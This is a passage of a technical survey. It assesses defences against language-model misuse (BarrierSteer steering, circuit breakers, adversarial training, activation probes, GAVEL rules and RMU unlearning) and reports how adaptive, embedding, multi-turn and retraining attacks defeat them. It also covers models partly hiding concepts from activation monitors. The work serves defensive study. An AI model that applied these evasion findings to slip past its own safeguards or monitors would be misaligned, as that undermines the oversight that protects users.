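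While the model writes, the software compares its activation at the new token, hₜ, with the one before, hₜ₋₁. If the new activation lies in the safe set, the software leaves it alone. Otherwise it looks for the movement u that is closest to the model's own movement, hₜ − hₜ₋₁, and satisfies the barrier condition

∇b(hₜ)·u + α(b(hₜ) − δ) ≥ 0

It then replaces hₜ with hₜ₋₁ + u. The gradient ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest, so the first term is the rate at which b changes along u. The threshold δ is normally 0, and α now sets how strongly the rule corrects the state. When the state is unsafe, the second term is negative, so b has to rise, and the further the state is outside the safe set, the faster b has to rise.

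Suppose an activation has two entries, with b(h) = h₁, α = 1 and δ = 0, so a state is safe when its first entry is at least 0.

1. The model moves from (0.5, 1) to (−0.5, 1.2). Its own movement is (−1, 0.2), and b is now −0.5, which is unsafe.
2. The gradient of h₁ is (1, 0), so the condition becomes u₁ − 0.5 ≥ 0, or u₁ ≥ 0.5.
3. The closest movement to (−1, 0.2) that meets it is (0.5, 0.2).
4. The corrected state is (0.5, 1) + (0.5, 0.2) = (1.0, 1.2). Here b = 1.0, so the state satisfies the barrier.

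If the real harm occurs whenever h₂ exceeds 1.1, it still occurs in the corrected state, where h₂ = 1.2. The calculation is correct, but the barrier does not depend on h₂, so the correction leaves h₂ unchanged.

A developer may want separate barriers for, say, violence and privacy. BarrierSteer combines K of them into one:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ(bₖ(h) − δ))

The result varies smoothly and is slightly below the smallest of the separate values. With δ = 0 and κ = 10, barriers of 0.5 and 0.2 combine to about 0.195. Every separate barrier is therefore satisfied if B(h) ≥ 0. The software can apply one correction with a direct formula.

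Tran and colleagues prove that this correction always meets the barrier condition for B, assuming that the barriers are smooth and that a straight-line approximation describes the activation's movement over one step. Under those assumptions, a state inside the combined safe set stays inside, and the violation of a state outside shrinks to at most e^(−α) times its previous size at each step. In the main experiments α is 0.01, so the guaranteed shrinkage is about 1% per token, and one correction may leave the state unsafe. In the two-entry example, if the model moves from (−2, 1) to (−2.5, 1.2) and α is 0.01, the corrected state is (−1.975, 1.2).

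Tran and colleagues say they offer no worst-case guarantee about text. The training data cover a tiny part of the possible activations, and later layers can still produce harmful text from an activation that passes the check. In Schneider's terms, they have replaced "never give harmful help", which has no definite violation, with "keep this activation in this set", which has one. That is progress towards an enforceable rule, but the guarantee covers harm only as far as the learned barrier captures it.

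The closest earlier method is SaP, which Chen, As and Krause published in 2025. Like BarrierSteer, it learns a safe region from labelled activations, but it builds the region from 30 flat boundaries and uses gradient descent to find a nearby safe state each time the model's activations leave it. Tran and colleagues measured 191 milliseconds per corrected token for SaP and 2.4 for BarrierSteer. They compared the two on models from four families, using 80 harmful behaviours held out of the training data.

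| Share of attacks that succeeded | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine attack methods, no defence | 19.5% | 51.2% | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| Nine attack methods, SaP | 8.0% | 23.9% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Nine attack methods, BarrierSteer | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Adaptive attack, no defence | 70.0% | 74.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Adaptive attack, SaP | 67.3% | 70.0% | 76.0% | 63.3% |
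| Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer | 53.0% | 19.6% | 1.6% | 24.8% |

The near-zero figures come from tests on new requests, but the nine attack methods used in those tests had also supplied the training data. The tenth attack was not used in training and adapts to the defended model. BarrierSteer still helped on every model against this attack, but far less evenly. On Gemma, the rate had a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs, and a simpler method that removes one fixed direction did better, at 32%.

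The researchers describe the models' general abilities as largely intact, which the figures support for three of the four models. On the fourth, Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Raising α to 1 on the same model cut the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless test prompts, up from 28%.

In a further experiment on Gemma, the researchers used the learned barrier only to decide when to add an ordinary steering vector, and the nine attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time. Most of the gain therefore comes from computing a new correction for each state, rather than from knowing when to intervene. On Qwen2-1.5B, they trained 14 barriers for separate categories of harm. A single barrier lowered the rate of harmful answers from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together lowered it to 0.9%.

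### The four questions applied to steering

A fixed steering vector makes the same change at every token, without checking for any triggering event. Conditional steering applies a change when the activations match a condition, and BarrierSteer does so when an activation leaves the learned set. All three adjust the activation and let the model continue writing, whereas a reference monitor would refuse the request.

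Someone who can only send text cannot remove the vector or the barrier, but anyone who holds the weights can run the model without either. If an attacker fine-tunes the model through a provider, the provider still controls the steering software, but the training changes the weights for which the developer computed the vector. The old vector may then have a different effect, so the provider would have to test it again.

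The forbidden event can happen while any of these controls is running. BarrierSteer could come closer to a reference monitor if the software stopped the answer whenever the corrected activation was still outside the learned set. It would then always enforce b(h) ≥ 0 at that layer, but the text could still be harmful for the reason in the worked example.

When a control adds a fixed vector to a model's activations, an evaluator can prove that the software performed the addition but must estimate everything else from tests. BarrierSteer adds a theorem about its learned barriers, but the evaluator must then prove that the barriers themselves are correct. The four barriers that the researchers trained for Qwen2-1.5B contain 23.6 million parameters in total, far more than the number of instructions that made GCOS III too large to analyse.

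## Does representation rerouting block every route to harmful output?

Representation rerouting changes the model's weights, so every answer comes from the altered model. Steering vectors and learned barriers, by contrast, work only while the serving software applies them, and the software could skip that step. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version of representation rerouting.

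Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but if a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model can write the harmful answer as well as ever. Zou and colleagues therefore targeted the model's activations while it writes such an answer. They argued that these activations don't depend on the attack that produced the answer, so a developer would have to cover only a well-defined set of outputs, not every possible wording of a request. If they were right, rerouting would come close to complete mediation, because every route to the harmful answer would pass through activations that training had disrupted.

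### The training objective

Training uses a set of harmful text and a retain set, which contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound harmful. For Llama 3, the retain set also contains refusals. A model that already refuses well rarely reaches the activations that the researchers wanted to change, so they removed harmful requests from the training text and kept the harmful answers.

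They froze one copy of the original model and trained another. Let h be the frozen copy's activation on a piece of harmful text, and h′ the trained copy's activation on the same text. The rerouting loss is

L_s = max(0, h·h′ / (‖h‖‖h′‖))

The fraction is the cosine between the two activations. If h = (3, 4) and h′ = (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the loss is high. If h′ is instead (−4, 3), the two are at right angles and the loss is 0. Turning h′ further can't reduce the loss, because it never goes below 0.

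The retain loss is the distance between the two copies' activations, r and r′, on ordinary text:

L_r = ‖r − r′‖

At step t out of T, training minimises

L = α(1 − t/2T)L_s + α(t/2T)L_r

where α sets the overall scale. Nearly all the weight is on rerouting at the start. Halfway through, the split is 75% to 25%, and at the end it is equal. Training therefore begins by disrupting harmful activations and gradually puts more effort into protecting ordinary ones.

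Zou and colleagues applied representation rerouting to layers 10 and 20 of Llama 3 8B. When they gave the rerouted model the opening words of a harmful answer, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's at layer 10 and beyond, before it had generated any text. A model in this state often produces nonsense.

### The original results

The researchers tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on HarmBench requests, using attacks not used in training. The table shows the share of requests that succeeded.

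| | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Added text from a gradient-based search | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attack on input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
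| Attack on later activations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Input embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. An attacker who sets them directly can choose values that no text would produce.

Rerouting appeared to reduce general performance only slightly. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3. A Mistral model that other researchers had trained against one particular attack scored 6.00, and attacks on it still succeeded 31.7% of the time on average. However, rerouting raised Llama 3's refusal rate on ordinary requests from 2.2% to 6.2%.

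Zou and colleagues also rerouted a model that accepts images. The rerouted model complied 84% less often than the original on 133 harmful requests with images altered to defeat its safeguards. Rerouting cut compliance by a similar proportion in a test of 100 harmful actions by an AI agent, even when the attacker forced the agent to begin the action.

### Later tests

Schwinn and Geisler (2024) retested the same two models in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. Their attacks on input embeddings succeeded 100% of the time, compared with the 15.7% and 9.6% reported in the original paper. They add that this level of access is unrealistic for closed models and that the attacks matter mostly for open-weight ones.

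Some of the answers counted as successes may be of little use to an attacker. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) reports separate embedding attacks on the rerouted Llama 3. One automated judge counted 90% of the harmful behaviours as successes and another counted 29%. The first judge tends to score an answer by its opening words, even when the rest is nonsense. But Schwinn and Geisler, who used that first judge, checked 20 random answers by hand and found only one that it had wrongly called harmful, so the judge's mistakes probably don't explain their result.

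Rerouting should work best against attackers who can only send text, and it still does well on fixed sets of attacks. *TraceRouter++* (2026) reports that a rerouted Mistral 7B resisted an average of 90.6% of attempts across five kinds of attack, compared with under 7% for the original model. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) sent rerouted models 1,900 attack prompts developed on 19 other models, a realistic approach for someone who cannot see the target's weights. None succeeded against Llama 3, and 1% succeeded against Mistral.

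The same experiment found a side effect that the original evaluation had missed. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the rerouted Llama 3 gave garbled replies 77% of the time and the rerouted Mistral 22%. Counting refusals doesn't detect this, because gibberish isn't a refusal, and the general ability scores barely changed. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained the circuit breakers for this comparison, and more careful tuning might have done less damage. However, *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration* (2025) also reports that circuit breakers often produce replies unrelated to the question.

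Attackers who adapt to the defence succeed far more often than fixed sets of test attacks do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used an adaptive search over text inputs to reach 100% success against circuit breakers on HarmBench. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. A provider could make such a search harder by limiting attempts or closing suspicious accounts, but that protection would come from the provider's software and would be separate from rerouting.

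An ordinary conversation over several turns can also draw harmful output from a rerouted model. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single requests. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft ran 20 automated conversations for each of ten harmful goals against the rerouted Llama 3. An automated scorer judged 54.2% successful, only slightly fewer than for the original model. The exact figure is uncertain because the scorer sometimes disagreed with the researchers' own definition of success, but they confirmed by hand that five such conversations worked.

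### Why sampled examples do not cover every route

Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the activations in those five conversations. They trained a classifier to distinguish the rerouted model's activations on harmful training text from those on the retain set. It was 99.9% accurate on single requests it had not seen. By the end of the conversations, the activations for the harmful answers lay closer to the benign group. When the researchers placed the same answers after a direct harmful request, the activations shifted towards the harmful group.

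This is strong evidence against the premise of rerouting. An activation depends on all the preceding text, so the same harmful words can have different activations in different contexts. Rerouting had disrupted one route to those words but left another open.

The training objective allows this because the rerouting loss is an average over the harmful examples that the developer collected. A loss of zero means that the old and new activations are at right angles, or further apart, on those examples and at the chosen layers. It does not limit the activations that other inputs produce. Zou and colleagues saw this effect when they trained separate models on six categories of harm. How well each model resisted requests from another category depended largely on how close that category was to its training data.

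Simko and colleagues translated 159 harmful behaviours into five languages and randomised the capital letters. For each version, they divided the distance or angle by which rerouting had moved its activations by the same measure for the plain English version. A ratio of 1 would mean that the protection carried over fully. For circuit breakers, the ratio for the worst-covered version of each behaviour averaged 0.49 by angle and 0.63 by distance.

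Even on the training examples, a right angle between the original and rerouted activations does not prove that the model has lost any information. For example, a quarter turn changes (3, 4) to (−4, 3). If a model gave every harmful activation a quarter turn, the rerouting loss would be zero, but a later layer could turn the activations back and produce the original answer. Rerouted models write nonsense, which suggests that this doesn't usually happen, but the loss alone can't rule it out.

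Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks, that a defender has to anticipate every path because an attacker needs only one. Rerouting has no equivalent of the reserved register in software fault isolation, so its coverage depends on the examples used in training.

### Training against disturbed activations

One response is to train on more than the activations that the examples happen to produce. Latent adversarial training searches for small disturbances to the activations that would bring out a harmful answer, then trains the model to behave safely despite them. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets out the objective:

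min over θ, max over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖ < 6

Here f(x) is the activation that request x produces at some layer, g is the rest of the model, and θ is the weights. The loss L is low when the model is likely to give a particular answer. The search looks for a δ that makes the safe answer y less likely and the harmful answer ỹ more likely, and the change to θ does the reverse. Training therefore covers a region around each sampled activation. The region has a fixed size, though, and a search of 16 steps may miss the worst disturbance within it.

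Simko and colleagues combined this idea with rerouting. Unlike the original loss, theirs also pulls harmful activations towards one another and pushes them away from ordinary ones. The table compares three versions of Llama 3 8B on attacks that set input embeddings directly.

| | Success, lenient judge | Success, stricter judge | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 90.2% | 29.3% | 75.4% |
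| New loss | 65.9% | 12.2% | 74.3% |
| New loss and disturbed activations | 75.6% | 4.9% | 74.9% |

The new loss is a clear improvement, but the two judges give conflicting results on whether the disturbances help further. Mistral remained more vulnerable than Llama 3, and the researchers say their method is not guaranteed to stop every attack. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) reports that RepBend, an earlier successor, cut attack success by up to 95%. In Simko and colleagues' tests, the RepBend model's mathematics score fell to 49%.

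Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that disturbing activations leaves a separate problem, which is that the training requests represent only a small part of ordinary language. Their method, distributional adversarial training, uses a second model to write many plausible requests that could lead to a given harmful answer. It then trains against disturbances to the embeddings of those requests. They compared the methods on 100 harmful behaviours with Llama 3 8B:

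| | Gradient-based search | Random variations | Requests written by a second model | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

A developer who tested circuit breakers only with the gradient-based search would have found the 3% result but not the 94% result. The new method has a large advantage, but its training used the same general kind of request as the strongest attack in the test. The model trained with it answered only 46% of the harmless prompts in one test, compared with 66% for the original model.

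Hu and colleagues prove a bound for their approach. Let R be the average loss over real language, counting the worst disturbance for each request, and R′ the same average over the generated requests. Then

|R − R′| ≤ 2Mε

where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the generated requests differ from real ones. Better generated requests therefore make the training average a better guide to real use. But nobody knows the true distribution of real requests, so nobody can measure ε exactly. R is also an average, and a low average gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the request.

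### Hosted models and downloaded weights

The answers to the four questions depend partly on who holds the weights.

| Question | Provider hosts the model | Someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What event does it decide on? | None | None |
| Who can remove it? | The provider; a customer who fine-tunes may weaken it | Whoever holds the weights |
| Can the forbidden event happen while it is in place? | Yes, in 54.2% of Bullwinkel and colleagues' conversations | Yes, in every case that Schwinn and Geisler tested |
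| What can anyone prove? | That the server is running the rerouted weights | Nothing about which weights the holder is running |

Rerouting makes no decision in either setting. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when the activations have been rerouted and stops the response. The system would then decide whether to release the response, but that decision would depend on the probe.

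Someone who can only send text to a hosted model cannot remove the rerouting, so it meets the tamper-proof requirement for that attacker. The provider can also confirm that the rerouting is in place by comparing the weights loaded on the server with a stored copy. However, models with the rerouting in place still gave harmful answers in the text-only tests.

Someone who downloads a rerouted model can train it further or attack its embeddings directly. They may not need to, because they can also download the original Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

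## Can a detector that reads activations act as the checkpoint?

An activation probe can determine whether an answer may continue if the serving software stops the answer whenever the probe's score passes a threshold. Rerouting and fixed steering vectors provide no such check. BarrierSteer also contains a detector, but uses it only to choose when to adjust the activations. Of the five families of control, a probe that can stop the answer is the closest to Anderson's reference validation mechanism.

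A probe can read activations from the user's prompt, before the model writes anything, or from the answer as the model writes it. Some models write out their reasoning before answering, which gives a probe more time. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) reports that a linear probe on activations from the reasoning predicted unsafe final answers better than any monitor that read the text, and could predict them before the reasoning was complete.

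### Training a probe and choosing a threshold

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest is a linear probe, which a developer trains as follows:

1. Collect prompts and label each one harmful (1) or harmless (0).
2. Run the model on each prompt, record the activations at one middle layer, and average them over all the tokens to get a list of numbers x.
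3. Compute a score s = w·x + b, and convert it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).
4. Adjust w and b until p is as close as possible to the labels.

Suppose training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A prompt with average activations (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.82. The software blocks this prompt if the threshold is 0.5 and allows it if the threshold is 0.9.

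The choice of threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted error on separate data. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted to avoid blocking ordinary users. They counted a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half as much as a missed attack.

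Developers may have very few harmful examples to train on, especially if they want to detect a model that misbehaves only rarely. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used one to ten positive examples to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of each. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, the best probes caught about 9 percentage points more spam and 3 points more dishonesty. Adding spam examples written by a language model also helped, but too many made the probes worse. Spam is a simple concept for a language model, so the evidence for detecting subtle misbehaviour is weaker than the title suggests.

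### Long prompts and unfinished answers

Averaging over all the tokens fails when the harmful part is short. If ten consecutive tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.99 and the prompt passes. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, which here is 10. The table compares this probe with a linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to classify the same requests.

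| | Linear probe | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: very long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
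| Missed: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten by a model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The windowed probe is a large improvement, and it takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to run the language model because the activations already exist. But using the highest score creates more chances for a false alarm. Another probe, which relied on the highest-scoring single tokens, missed none of the very long attacks but flagged 82% of the very long harmless prompts.

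A probe that reads answers has a further difficulty. The training label covers the whole exchange, but the probe has to decide while the model is still writing, and a harmful answer may begin with harmless words. BarrierSteer's training simply labelled those words unsafe. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found a better solution. They average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens and weight the training loss at position t by

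wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

where zₜ is the averaged score there. If the scores at three positions are −3, −3 and 2, the third gets about 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, training therefore puts almost no pressure on the probe to call the first two positions harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm.

A probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 was tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real user conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a separate classifier made by fine-tuning the smaller language model Claude Haiku 4.5, but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The attackers had not been working against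 this probe, so the 1.4% does not measure how well it resists someone who adapts to it.

### Spending more on doubtful cases

Since a probe takes almost no compute, a developer can run it on every request and save checks that need more compute for the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. Their system allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. In their tests, the system made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide.

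Cunningham and colleagues use a similar arrangement to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score passes a low threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). They ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it refuse queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran one large classifier on every exchange.

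Hired attackers then made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, but no attack got such answers to all eight. The earlier design had two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. These counts are too small to establish which system is safer, though the evidence for the saving in computation is much stronger.

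A harmful exchange that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the second classifier, so the whole system misses at least as many attacks as the probe does at that threshold, however good the second classifier is. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) lists more stages for the company's internal monitoring, starting with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response.

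The extra computation can also go into the probe itself. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear score with products of activations:

s = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + …

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. The third can represent cases where two activations matter only in combination, and later terms cover larger combinations. The software adds a term only if the probability so far is not close to 0 or 1. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, the full version improved the F1 score by 0.04 to 1.35 points on four models, for example from 88.0 to 88.9 on Gemma 3 27B. The F1 score combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

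An evaluator can calculate exactly how much each pair of activations added to the score. But an activation is only a number at a position in a list, so knowing that the activations at positions 4830 and 2483 together raised the score doesn't explain the decision to a person.

### Rules over named patterns

GAVEL is an attempt to make the decision readable. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, train a small network to recognise 23 named patterns in the activations, such as "create content", "threaten" and "payment tools". To collect training data for a pattern, they have the model revise short texts that illustrate it while thinking about it, and record the activations. The developer then combines the patterns into rules. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or clicking a malicious link, is

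create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information)

"Click" and "provide" mean that the model's text tells someone to click or provide something. The software keeps a list of the patterns that have appeared in the conversation and acts when they satisfy the whole rule. If the model writes an email asking the reader to provide a password, the first and third patterns are present and the rule fires.

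A person can spot a mistake in such a rule by reading it. For example, GAVEL's rule against election propaganda is "create content AND electoral politics", which would also cover a neutral guide to voting. Nobody could find such a mistake in the weights of an ordinary probe. The developer can also correct the rule without retraining anything.

On Mistral 7B, GAVEL had an average balanced accuracy of 96% over nine kinds of misuse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones allowed. A classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse reached 92%. GAVEL also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although its training texts were in English, and it added less than 1% to the running time. Its false alarm rate was close to zero on harmless test conversations that a language model wrote about related subjects, but 8.8% on UltraChat,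 a separate collection of general conversations. This suggests that the rules are less precise outside the subjects the developers wrote them for.

The rules are small enough to meet Anderson's requirement for complete analysis, but the network that recognises the patterns is not. An evaluator can prove that the software blocks the answer whenever "create content" and "click" are both marked present, but can only test whether the network marks them correctly. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave attacks on the patterns to future work.

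### An error rate and a guarantee

A hypothetical service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its detector misses 1% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which is better than most of the results above.

- Of the 1,000 harmful requests, the detector catches 990 and 10 pass.
- Of the remaining 99,999,000 requests, it flags about 100,000.

So only about 1% of the alarms are correct. A second classifier could clear 99% of the false alarms, leaving about 1,000. If it also wrongly cleared 5% of the harmful requests that reached it, about 50 more would get through, for a total of 60. The windowed probe's false-alarm rate on coding prompts was 0.7%, which would produce about 700,000 false alarms a day at the same volume.

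The 1% miss rate is less reassuring against a single attacker. As with the monitor that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one miss. Real attempts aren't independent, because a probe that reads only the prompt gives an identical prompt the same score each time. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a request that the probe catches, but can keep using one that it misses and share it with others.

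An error rate is an average over the requests in a test, while a reference monitor's guarantee covers every single request. The bounds register on the HIS 635 refused every address outside the program's area, including any that an attacker had picked after studying the hardware. There could be millions of harmful requests that a detector with a 1% miss rate always allows. Lowering the rate to 0.01% would make such requests rarer in the test data, but it wouldn't show that an attacker couldn't find one.

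The detector can still be worth having. In the invented service, it stops 990 harmful requests a day, many of them probably from people who would not spend long looking for a way around it. It also lets the provider see failed attempts. If the provider closed an account at its third correct alarm, and attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 3% chance of getting anything through first. The attacker could open new accounts, and the provider would need to confirm alarms before punishing anyone, but an attack would still take more effort than if attempts were unlimited. The one serious vulnerability in Cunningham and colleagues' final system took 30 hours to find.

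### The model produces the evidence

A program on the HIS 635 also supplied the address that the bounds register checked. This did no harm, because the hardware then used the same address it had checked. A program that gave a false address would only reach the wrong location. With a probe, the software checks a score but releases text. The score usually corresponds to the text, but nothing in the network guarantees that it will.

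In the two-number example above, w was (2, −1). Activations of (0, 0) and (1, 2) both give w·x = 0, so the probe cannot tell them apart, although later layers might turn them into different answers. A real linear probe reads one direction out of several thousand. Activations can look harmless to a detector while the model's behaviour is harmful. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) found that some open-weight models can partly hide a concept from such detectors in simple tasks when instructed to.

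Running the probe on every token and protecting it from tampering do not solve this problem, because a probe that works exactly as designed can still give the wrong result from misleading activations. Adding a different kind of detector helps somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a text classifier agreed less closely than two text classifiers did, and that combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. However, the same model produces both the activations and the text that these detectors read.

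## Does unlearning remove a capability or only hide it?

Misleading activations can defeat a detector, but they wouldn't matter if the model no longer had the dangerous knowledge. In Anderson's terms, the object would be gone, so there would be no access to check. Unlearning aims for this, but it provides a guarantee only if training has erased the knowledge and not just stopped the model from using it. Similarly, many operating systems delete a file by erasing its index entry, which leaves the contents on the disk for anyone with the right software to read.

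### Representation misdirection and the WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. The test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry). Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the experts who wrote the questions asked about precursors to the hazardous knowledge or topics close to it. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

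The method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. As in representation rerouting, the developer trains a copy of the model on two sets of text, here one to forget and one to retain, and compares its activation h′ for each token with the original model's activation h. The developer also picks a random direction u of length 1 and keeps it fixed throughout. The two losses are averages over tokens:

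L_forget = average of ‖h′ − cu‖² on hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h′ − h‖² on ordinary text

Training minimises L_forget + αL_retain, where c sets the length of the target and α sets how much the ordinary text counts.

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token with activation (2, 1) has a forget loss of 4² + 7² = 65, and training moves the activation towards the target. If the same weight change shifts an ordinary token's activation from (1, 3) to (1.5, 3), the retain loss is 0.25. With α = 100, this adds 25 to the total loss, which pushes training towards weight changes that affect ordinary activations less.

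Representation rerouting pushes harmful activations away from their old values without setting a new target. RMU pushes them all towards one large, meaningless vector, which is difficult for later layers to process. On Yi-34B, an open-weight model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 75.3% to 30.7% and on the cybersecurity questions from 49.7% to 29.0%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 72.6% to 70.6%. Accuracy fell much more in related subjects, from 57.2% to 22.3% in virology and from 84% to 46% in computer security.

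Other methods work on the model's output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the text to be forgotten, making each correct next token less likely. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the text to be retained, so it minimises −L_forget + L_retain, where both losses now measure how badly the model predicts the text. Preference-based methods, such as negative preference optimisation (NPO), treat the text to be forgotten as an answer that people have rejected. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, methods that change the weights risk severely damaging the model's general ability. They also rely on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions reveal whatever knowledge it still has.

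### Three meanings of "removed"

Researchers who say that a model has lost some knowledge may mean any of three things:

- The model no longer answers questions about it.
- No decoder can read the knowledge from the model's activations.
- Retraining does not restore it quickly.

RMU succeeds in lowering models' accuracy on the questions themselves. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on every layer of the unlearned models. The probes chose the right answer only slightly more often than chance, so the researchers concluded that RMU had done more than mask the knowledge.

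However, a failed probe shows only that this particular probe could not find the knowledge. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that intervening on the activations, without retraining, substantially raised the RMU model's score on the biology questions. The same kind of intervention recovered 64% of the accuracy lost under NPO, but the tests could not confirm any recovery for gradient difference. Control interventions had no significant effect. A probe also reads only the activations that a particular input produces, so it can miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but does not appear in those activations.

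RMU failed the retraining test in the original paper, where an unlearned Mistral 7B recovered its score on the cybersecurity questions after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text. They had designed RMU for providers that keep the weights private and can apply unlearning as the last step before serving the model. For these providers, recovery through retraining matters less than whether a user can extract the knowledge by prompting. But Li and colleagues acknowledged that RMU, which changes only three layers, might obscure knowledge more than remove it.

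### Retraining on unrelated facts

A model that scores well after retraining may have recovered old knowledge or learned it again from the new examples. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test designed to distinguish these possibilities.

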